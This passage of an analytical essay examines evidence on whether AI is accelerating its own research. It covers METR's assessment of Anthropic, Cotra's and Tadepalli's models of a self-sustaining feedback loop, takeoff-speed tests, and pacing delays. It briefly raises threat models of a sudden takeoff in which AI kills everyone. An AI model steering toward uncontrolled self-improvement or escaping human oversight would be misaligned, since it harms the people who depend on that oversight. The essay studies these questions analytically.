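In the self-feeding and fixed-computing cases, the AI is equally good and ideas get harder at the same rate, so the difference in outcome comes entirely from the chips. Computing power doesn't have to double each round to keep the loop going. If it grew by 20% each round, *a* would be 1.55 and the rounds would slowly get shorter.

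Even the self-feeding loop starts slowly. After three rounds, the company is about eight months ahead of where it would have been at one doubling a year. The next seven rounds take less than eighteen months in total and put it more than six years ahead. This is runaway growth rather than a jump, because no single round differs sharply from the one before.

### How much research AI does already

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that the company's agents did about three days of work for each day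 its researchers did.

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that three times as much machine labour does not necessarily mean three times as much research. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but they also had much more computing power, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise the agents caused. A person also had to step in at least once on more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range.

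OpenAI followed this in November with a second study called *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often agents finish a task with no human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

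The rate doubled for the shorter tasks and nearly tripled for the longer ones in seven months. But agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. The heaviest users spent as much as $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over to AI, so they do not measure the share of research that AI does. OpenAI also had to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. A project that needs both kinds of work will move at the speed of the slower one.

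### From faster coding to faster research

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff added eight times as much code per person per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. In July, Thomas Kwa of METR asked how much faster this made the research as a whole. Kwa (2026) assumed that researchers used to spend about half their time coding, and that

research output = √(code × other work)

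With eight times the code and no change in the other work, output rises by √8, or about 2.8 times.

Kwa argues that the eightfold rise in code implies the extra code was worth something, provided that researchers spend their time sensibly. If code were worth little without the thinking that goes with it, they would have written much less. Even if AI did all their coding instantly, they would have only twice as much time for everything else, so they would have no use for more than twice the code.

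More lines of code may not mean a matching rise in useful work. Coding with AI can be more fun than the rest of the job, and much of the new code may do things nobody would have bothered to do by hand. AI also tends to write more lines for the same purpose. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If the figure at Anthropic is 1.83, useful code rose by a factor of 4.4 and research output by a factor of 2.1. Kwa settled on about 2.5, and others at METR disagreed with the argument.

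Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments, so the company's overall progress speeds up less than their work does. If labour contributes slightly more to progress than computing power, researchers who work 2.8 times as fast make overall progress about 1.8 times as fast. In April, Anthropic had estimated that its own speed-up was "well short of" a doubling and was mostly in engineering rather than research judgement.

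### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR sent staff to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether progress itself had sped up. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training runs, hiring and AI use. METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

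| What METR estimated | Result |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times as fast; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
| Growth of Anthropic's own version of the ECI since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same growth under other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same growth with every developer's models included | 1.4 times |
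| Share of the present acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80% |

A year at 1.9 times the old rate puts Anthropic about eleven months ahead of its previous trend. That is a large trend break by the field's standards, but it accumulated over a year instead of arriving with one model.

The 80% is a guess that METR calls substantially uncertain. METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, but that AI explains most of the present pace. It is confident that training runs did not simply grow faster than before. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions entirely on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers saw early signs that this might change soon.

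Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the redactions protected secrets that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to list the evidence it had seen but could not describe, which included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks.

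*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations and lives on donations, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised the redactions. Nothing suggests that the findings are wrong, but readers have to take the central judgement on trust.

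The assessment surprised people who had been forecasting AI's effect on its own development. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even the most aggressive version of the group's August forecast gave less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. METR wrote in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

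### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material.

Models improve through both bigger training runs and better algorithms. If each used to supply half the progress and only the algorithmic part has sped up, algorithms must now improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If algorithms used to supply two-thirds, 2.5 times as fast is enough. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

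Better algorithms require both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power has not sped up, labour has to rise by the square of the improvement, so a two- to threefold improvement takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour every month. Cotra concludes that the effect on labour today may be about tenfold, as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passes. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelvefold.

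If such gains keep compounding, superintelligence would arrive within a year, according to what Cotra calls the naive extrapolation. Lifland and colleagues extended several trends and mostly reached similar dates for an earlier milestone, AI so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than the AI.

| What they extended | When AI reaches that level |
|---|---|
| Recent gains in models' research judgement, with no further speed-up | By the end of 2027 |
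| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| The group's full model, using only runs that match METR's 1.7-fold figure | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods use the same company's data from about the same year. The full model is also the one that did not predict the speed-up, and its makers had not worked out why when they published the new forecast.

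The staff estimates also call for caution. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) found that a survey of employees provided little evidence because of its small sample, its wording and people's difficulty judging how much AI helps them. In one METR trial, programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Cotra's figure of ten is also four times Kwa's estimate for the spring. Some of that gap comes from real improvement since then, some from Kwa counting only help with coding, and the rest from different assumptions.

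### Did AI cause the speed-up?

After METR's report came out, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offered another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of short posts started that year and still in use. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from training models to reason that OpenAI got a year earlier. Progress at the frontier doubled its pace in 2024, almost entirely because of OpenAI's gains from this training. Anthropic's pace showed no such change that year but roughly doubled in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second doubling on top of the first, the frontier should now be moving at four times its old speed, but each company's pace has doubled only once.

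METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers fits this account. If this account is right, Cotra's extrapolation has little support, because a company can adopt a new training method only once. METR could reply only with the evidence that Anthropic redacted. It may also be that reasoning started the speed-up and AI assistance is sustaining it, which is close to what METR believes.

Others have asked whether Anthropic's progress sped up at all or only jumped once, when Claude Mythos Preview appeared. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, another name for the feedback loop), Mowshowitz (2026) says a single jump is defensible based on public models alone. It is harder to defend when unreleased models are included, and adding the latest of them raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9 times. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's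 graph and found that it also fits quite well to assume a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one, which is a smaller trend break than METR's.

The same post lists other changes. Anthropic has been hiring, and two of the eleven researchers METR quoted cited this as a cause. Spending on AI use per researcher has also risen steeply. At OpenAI, it doubled in about five weeks last summer, to $7,500 a day for someone at the 90th percentile. Such spending can't keep doubling for long at any company.

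### Two conditions for a self-sustaining loop

Even if AI has sped up AI research, the acceleration may not sustain itself. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) examines the conditions under which AI progress would keep accelerating without new chips or more human researchers. Tadepalli distinguishes improvements in capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, from improvements in efficiency, the amount of work it does on each chip. Efficiency determines how many automated researchers a company can run.

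Most earlier models merged the two, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace a brilliant researcher. In Tadepalli's model the students cannot, because research needs many different tasks and more of one only partly makes up for a lack of another. The table applies the formula to a company with a fixed human staff and shows research capacity as a multiple of what the staff could do alone.

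| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour equal to the staff | AI labour ten times the staff | Unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4.3 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 2 | 11 | 367 |

If the company can run only as many automated researchers as it has human ones, making them more capable than the 50% level adds nothing, because there are too few of them to go round. If they can do only half the tasks, even an unlimited number leaves the humans as the bottleneck, and capacity never reaches six times its original level. Capability and efficiency therefore both have to grow fast enough. Tadepalli expresses this as two rates of return:

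efficiency returns = λη ÷ β

capability returns = λμ ÷ ((1 − σ)β)

η is how quickly efficiency rises as AI technology advances, and μ is how quickly the share of human-only tasks shrinks. β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. λ is below 1 when people and machines duplicate one another's work, and σ is how easily one kind of task can make up for another. Research has two returns, one in efficiency and one in the limit that human-only tasks impose. A return of 1 means that doubling the total research done so far doubles that quantity. The loop in which AI speeds up its own development sustains itself only if both returns are above 1, and the lower return determines how fast it runs.

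Tadepalli estimates capability returns of 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and efficiency returns of 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). In simulations that sampled each input according to its uncertainty, the loop sustained itself in 49% of runs, and efficiency returns were weaker than capability returns in 80%.

A return barely above 1 would produce a very slow explosion. In the model's long run, each doubling of cumulative research makes progress about 5% faster with a return of 1.07 and nearly three times as fast with a return of 2.52. With a return of 0.45, each doubling slows progress by about a third. The simulations therefore count as "explosions" both some cases that nobody would notice for years and others that would be over very quickly.

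Knowing exactly how fast efficiency improves would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the loop sustains itself, while knowing everything else would remove 24%. The loop sustained itself in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency improvement differ about tenfold. The capability estimate relies on METR's time horizon, which mostly reflects tasks with a clear right answer, so capability returns may be lower on the parts of research that depend on judgement.

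Tadepalli's model counts only the chips that run automated researchers. It leaves out the chips those researchers would need for experiments and training. Many people expect the feedback loop of AI speeding up its own development to stall because of limits on experiments and training.

### Waiting for experiments

Most ideas for improving AI have to be tested. A change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and a full-size test can tie up thousands of chips. If AI produces ten times as many ideas but a company has no more chips, most of those ideas will have to wait. OpenAI also warned in September that bottlenecks would probably keep overall progress from growing as fast as the amount of code it produces and the number of experiments it runs.

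Hendrik Luuk, a scientist at Pfizer, puts a limit on how much intelligence can help. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, imagines a researcher who picks the best available experiment with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If a share *r* of all possible experiments would be productive, then

chance of a productive experiment = β + (1 − β) × r

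If one experiment in ten is productive, a researcher with a β of 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time and one with a β of 0.9 succeeds 91% of the time, so the better researcher gets results 4.8 times as fast. This advantage can never exceed nine times, the ratio of the two values of β, however rare productive experiments become. Each experiment also takes the same amount of time regardless of the researcher's skill. In Luuk's simulations, a perfect researcher needed 902 units of time when experiments were slow and 9.4 when they were a hundred times faster.

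Luuk is mainly concerned with physical science and accepts that the limit is weaker for work done entirely on computers. AI research falls between the two, since small tests take minutes and large training runs take weeks or months. The formula also assumes that everyone runs the same experiments at the same cost. A better researcher might find a cheaper way to answer a question, or see that one test can answer several questions.

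Getting twice as much from each experiment would have the same effect as doubling the chips. If every round of the loop brought such a gain, the fixed-computing case in the simple model would become the self-feeding one. But such gains require good judgement about which experiments to run, and the models METR asked in November to design new tests of AI showed little of it.

In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026), who studies how far AI could speed up its own development, concludes that better models now add much more research labour than he had thought. Some economists had argued that extra labour would achieve almost nothing unless computing power also grew faster. If METR is right about the cause of the speedup, labour alone has roughly doubled the pace of progress, and that view is wrong. But a shortage of chips could still limit progress later, once labour has grown further.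 Davidson thinks that AI's contribution to its own development may or may not keep accelerating progress, but that full automation of AI research would make progress two to three times as fast even if it never accelerated after that.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. This is the best-informed judgement available, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell which ones METR examined.

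Secrecy could also make gradual acceleration look like a jump to people outside the company developing the AI. In the self-feeding case, the fourth, fifth and sixth rounds take just under twelve months in total. If a company kept its models private for that year and then released the latest one, its researchers would have seen gains every few weeks, but the public would see an eightfold improvement all at once. That is equal to three years of progress at the original pace.

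## Which observations would tell steady progress from a sudden jump?

An observation helps to decide between steady progress and a sudden jump only if it is more likely under one than under the other. People who expect fast, steady progress also expect startling new models several times a year, so the release of one does little to support a jump, even though people who expect a jump count it in their favour.

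### Weighing an observation

Suppose someone sees a 20% chance that a single advance will soon put AI years ahead of its trend, and an 80% chance of steady progress. A company then announces a result that had a 50% chance of appearing if the jump is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't. Out of 100 imagined futures, 20 contain a jump, and 10 of those produce the result. The other 80 are steady, and 16 of those produce it. Only these 26 futures are still possible, so

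chance of a jump = 10 ÷ (10 + 16) ≈ 38%

If the result had not appeared, a jump would have followed in 10 of the remaining 74 futures, or 14%. Anyone who would treat the result as evidence of a jump therefore has to treat its absence as evidence of steady progress.

A second result with the same odds would raise the 38% to 61%, but only if it was independent of the first, and AI results often aren't independent. For example, METR's time horizon tends to agree with Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index, and Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that this may be because both rely heavily on programming tasks. If so, a model trained unusually hard on code could score above trend on both for that one reason.

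Some proposed tests look weaker by this standard. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) suggests five ways to tell whether AI is still developing like earlier technologies or has broken with them. One is to check whether simple models of past progress still predict new results. This test separates the two views well, because a jump is by definition a failure of such predictions. Another is to look for AI systems that improve their own training without human oversight, but such a feedback loop can speed up research smoothly, so finding one would not show a jump. A third is to see whether law, schools and the labour market adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months, though very fast steady progress could also overwhelm them.

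### Christiano's economic test

Paul Christiano proposed a test based on world economic output. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he expects output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years.

Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that people will build a slightly worse version of general AI before the real thing, and that the worse version will already transform the economy. If general AI arrived in one leap, growth might go straight from ordinary to explosive. Past growth fits the gradual pattern better. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long, and found cases only before 3000 BC.

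*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* objects that AI could improve gradually and still fail this test. If AI produces a tiny share of world output, even rapid growth in that share is invisible in the total until AI is close to transforming everything. A reply to that post works through the simplest case, in which AI can replace people at any work and

world output = AI output + human output

If AI output triples every year, world output first doubles within a year in the year that AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. The table shows the same calculation for faster AI growth, assuming human output grows by 3% a year.

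| Yearly growth in AI output | AI output at the start of the first one-year doubling | Growth in world output over the four years before | Which doubling comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | About equal to human output | 2.2 times | Four-year |
| 5 times | About a third of human output | 1.5 times | One-year |
| 10 times | About an eighth of human output | 1.3 times | One-year |

AI output grows at a constant rate in all three rows, yet two of them fail the test. The test therefore measures how fast AI spreads through the economy more than how steadily it improves. A real jump could also pass the test if law or habit kept companies from using the new system widely for a few years.

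The test may also be settled too late to be useful. A four-year doubling of world output with no one-year doubling before it would settle the test in Christiano's favour. But the opposite result would come only after output had doubled within a single year, and by then the events that people wanted warning of would have happened. In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky mainly expected growth of about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. If he is right, the growth figures will look normal until that happens.

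### Revenue and output so far

AI companies' revenue responds to AI progress sooner than world output does. Todd calls it a favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. Customers rarely keep paying for a model that only does well on tests. The leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024 and 4.7 in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at a rate equivalent to eightfold a year.

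Faster growth in the two companies' combined revenue may only reflect a shift toward the faster-growing company. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic's about ten times. Suppose one company starts with $10 billion and grows 3.5 times a year, while another starts with $1 billion and grows ten times a year. Their combined revenue grows 4.1 times in the first year, 4.9 times in the second and 6.4 times in the third, though neither company's growth rate has changed. To detect a real acceleration, one would have to look at each company separately.

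Revenue is better evidence of how useful AI models are than of whether the latest one was a sudden jump. Anthropic's revenue roughly tripled in the first three months of 2026, but Todd doubted that this growth could last, because there weren't enough chips to serve so many customers. A company can also grow by taking customers from a rival, which doesn't show how quickly the most capable models are improving.

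Apart from the spending to build it, AI has had little effect on the wider economy. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom in data centres. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. But about one percentage point of that went on imports, which do not count towards American output, so the spending had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Including the effect of higher share prices brings the total to 0.6%. Furman thinks AI has also begun to raise productivity slightly, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

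That 0.3% doesn't distinguish steady AI progress from a sudden jump. It measures what companies spend in the hope of future demand, and they might spend as much before a jump as before ten years of steady progress. Overall economic growth doesn't distinguish them either. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the American economy grew in the third quarter at its fastest pace in a year, an annual rate of 3.4%, which would double output in about 21 years.

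Productivity, or output for a given amount of work and equipment, would be more informative, since it should rise when people get more done with AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve found only small effects so far. American productivity growth has picked up, but mostly for reasons that predate generative AI, and most firms use AI little or not at all. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a measure that removes the effect of working people and machines harder. That measure grew by 0.07% over the year to early 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5%.

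These low readings don't yet count against Christiano, who expects rapid growth only once AI is much more capable. They would count against him if AI took over nearly all AI research and the economy still grew by only 3% a year.

### The olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano did agree on one prediction that they could settle within a few years. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school pupils, with six very hard problems. In November 2021, they discussed whether an AI would win gold there by 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) sets out the terms. For the prediction to come true, an AI built before one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 had to be able to win gold under the contest's time limits. Christiano gave this a probability of 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

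In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Math Olympiad problems. Willison reports in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* that the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. People disagreed somewhat about the wording of the bet, since Yudkowsky had once spoken of the ability existing by the end of 2025. Christiano held to the stricter version, which required an AI built before the contest, on the page of a prediction market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The market eventually resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed it.

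Yudkowsky and Christiano bet their reputations rather than money. Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who trusted the two men equally beforehand should afterwards have given Yudkowsky's view about 67%. If no AI had won gold, the same person should have given Christiano's view only 52%, because both men had thought failure likely. Christiano called Yudkowsky's potential gain one "bit" of credit, meaning a doubling of the odds in Yudkowsky's favour.

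Christiano had also written in advance that a gold medal would raise his estimate of the chance of a hard takeoff from perhaps 30% to 50%, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. But he thought the bet was weak evidence about whether progress is continuous, because few people had invested in theorem proving, so his view about crowded fields did not apply, and there was almost no earlier trend to extrapolate. Neither man had studied the question for long. Some commenters on the post thought that a program built to work mechanically through geometry and certain kinds of algebra might get most of the way to gold in a lucky year.

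The path to the gold medal doesn't look much like a jump either. AI had reached silver-medal standard at the olympiad in July 2024, a year earlier, and Christiano had said that silver would not surprise him. Gold came earlier than he expected, which is evidence about how fast progress was rather than whether it was smooth. After the result, one commenter admitted losing track of what the disagreement had been about, and suspected that people had conflated Christiano's belief in late arrival with his belief in smooth progress.

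A bet closer to the real disagreement was hard to arrange. In the comments on the same post, Christiano put at least a 25% chance on automation causing four consecutive years of economic growth above 10% before 2045. Yudkowsky thought such growth less likely, but he could win early only if the world looked likely to end before four such years could happen, and the winnings would then be of little use to him.

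### Calm in the shops

Phones, laptops and speakers are poor evidence about the pace of research. Models small enough for a phone trail the most capable models by roughly one to two years, and most people keep a phone for several years. Suppose a laboratory made a huge advance in January 2027, phones on sale caught up eighteen months later, and a quarter of owners bought a new phone each year. Only a quarter of owners would have a phone with that advance by the middle of 2029.

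The devices on sale will almost certainly show no sudden change over the next year, whether AI progress is steady or has jumped. If the chance of seeing no sudden change is 95% after a jump and 97% under steady progress, seeing none would lower a 20% estimate of a jump to only 19.7%. A burst of new features would be nearly as uninformative, since cheaper memory alone can bring existing abilities to more buyers.

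Advances in AI reach chat apps much sooner than consumer devices, but the company running an app decides when to switch users to a new model, and a popular app may run a cheaper model than the company's best.

### What outsiders cannot see

The best evidence of a jump would probably appear first inside an AI company, which would decide how much of it to publish. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version of the same report, which METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private data that one of Anthropic's leading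 indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

Redaction alone is not a sign of a jump, since Anthropic would want to keep its secrets from competitors whether its progress was smooth or abrupt. Even full publication might not have settled the matter, because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain about them. Lorica notes that METR also lacked unrestricted access to the company's unreleased models.

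Chip rental prices could reveal a sudden jump even if a company tried to hide it. A laboratory with a secret model that could do a professional's job would profit from renting almost every chip it could find. Todd puts the rent of one widely used chip at about $2 an hour and typical American white-collar pay at about $50, so the rent could rise a long way. Rents had been falling by about 30% a year, then rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. Popular coding assistants or a shortage of parts could have caused that rise without any secret model. A fivefold rise in a few months, with chip production running normally, would be much harder to explain without one.

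The leading public tests often run out of hard questions within two years of release, according to Sarma and colleagues. After that, even a large jump in ability looks like a small gain at the top of the scale, so old tests are worst at measuring jumps when the most advanced systems have improved the most.

Sarma and colleagues recommend continuously tracking several indicators, including tests whose questions stay private and reports from AI researchers on how much AI helps them. They also propose thresholds at which planners should rethink any assumption that general AI is far off, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, or automating more than half of AI research. These thresholds are sensible warnings of fast progress, but steady progress will reach them too. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has a time horizon of about one working week. If the horizon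 keeps growing tenfold a year, it will pass three weeks around March 2027 without a jump. To detect a jump, forecasters would have to publish the expected date beforehand and measure how much earlier the models reach the threshold.

### Deliberate delay

A company can also change the trend on purpose. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called on developers to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. On 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company mainly wanted time to protect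 the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its makers intend. No security incident had prompted the delay.

The six-week postponement will be hard to detect in the data. At the current pace of about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, six weeks of progress equals 1.6 points, well within the error of a single score. The real effect is probably smaller, because researchers can keep improving methods while they wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

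Anthropic is also trying a second measure, which is to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Lifland expects this to have more effect than the first measure, if the company keeps doing it. He projects that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model of AI progress and found that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. A 60-day wait, the low end of what Amodei wants governments to require at first, would delay it by about four months. The effect is limited because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

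Outsiders cannot easily confirm such delays. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would expose a false claim made so publicly. If Anthropic's next model arrives late, the cause could be caution, an ordinary gap between training runs, or research that has become harder, and only the last would be evidence about how AI progresses.

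Delayed releases can make steady progress look sudden, more so than delayed training can, because gains a company made gradually in private appear all at once when it releases a model. Dating each model by when its training ended would mostly correct this, but companies seldom publish that date.

Laws could make the trend even harder to interpret. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes legislation that would limit how quickly companies can use new models to build better ones. Under such limits, smooth progress would be partly due to regulation, so it would no longer be good evidence that research advances in small steps.

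### Seven observations to watch

In the table, a jump means at least a year of progress at once. Outsiders could easily confuse anything much smaller with measurement error or an unusual release date. The thresholds are judgements and will need updating as the trends change.

| Observation | Steady progress predicts | A jump predicts | Reading in December 2026 | What would change one's mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
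| Epoch AI's capability index | Most new records within about five points of the trend line | One model 14 or more points above it | An unconfirmed score six points above, or five months ahead | A confirmed score 14 points above the line, on unchanged tests |
| METR's time horizon | About three working weeks in March 2027 | About thirty working weeks by then | About one working week, for a model released in September | A horizon ten times the forecast, on tasks that people have actually timed |
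| Research judgement | Useful ideas become more common over several models | One model goes from almost no useful ideas to mostly useful ones | None of the tests that AI designed was useful to METR's staff, as Newsroom America reported | A single new model whose test designs METR's staff mostly adopt |
| Pace of progress inside AI companies | Changes gradually from one model to the next | A year's progress arrives with one model | About double the old pace at Anthropic, with most of the best evidence redacted | Dated internal scores that show one leap, or many small gains |
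| AI companies' revenue | Each company's growth rate changes slowly | Growth leaps at one company without losses at its rivals | Eightfold a year in early 2026, probably helped by Anthropic's rising share; Todd gives no later figure | A leap in total spending on AI soon after one model's release, with prices unchanged |
| Economic output | Growth reaches 10 to 20% a year before AI can do nearly everything | Growth stays ordinary until then | 3.4% a year in the United States, according to Rainey, which fits both | Several years above 10%, or 3% growth after AI has taken over AI research |
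| AI features on devices | Little change within a year | Little change within a year | Calm, which fits both | Almost nothing that shops sell |
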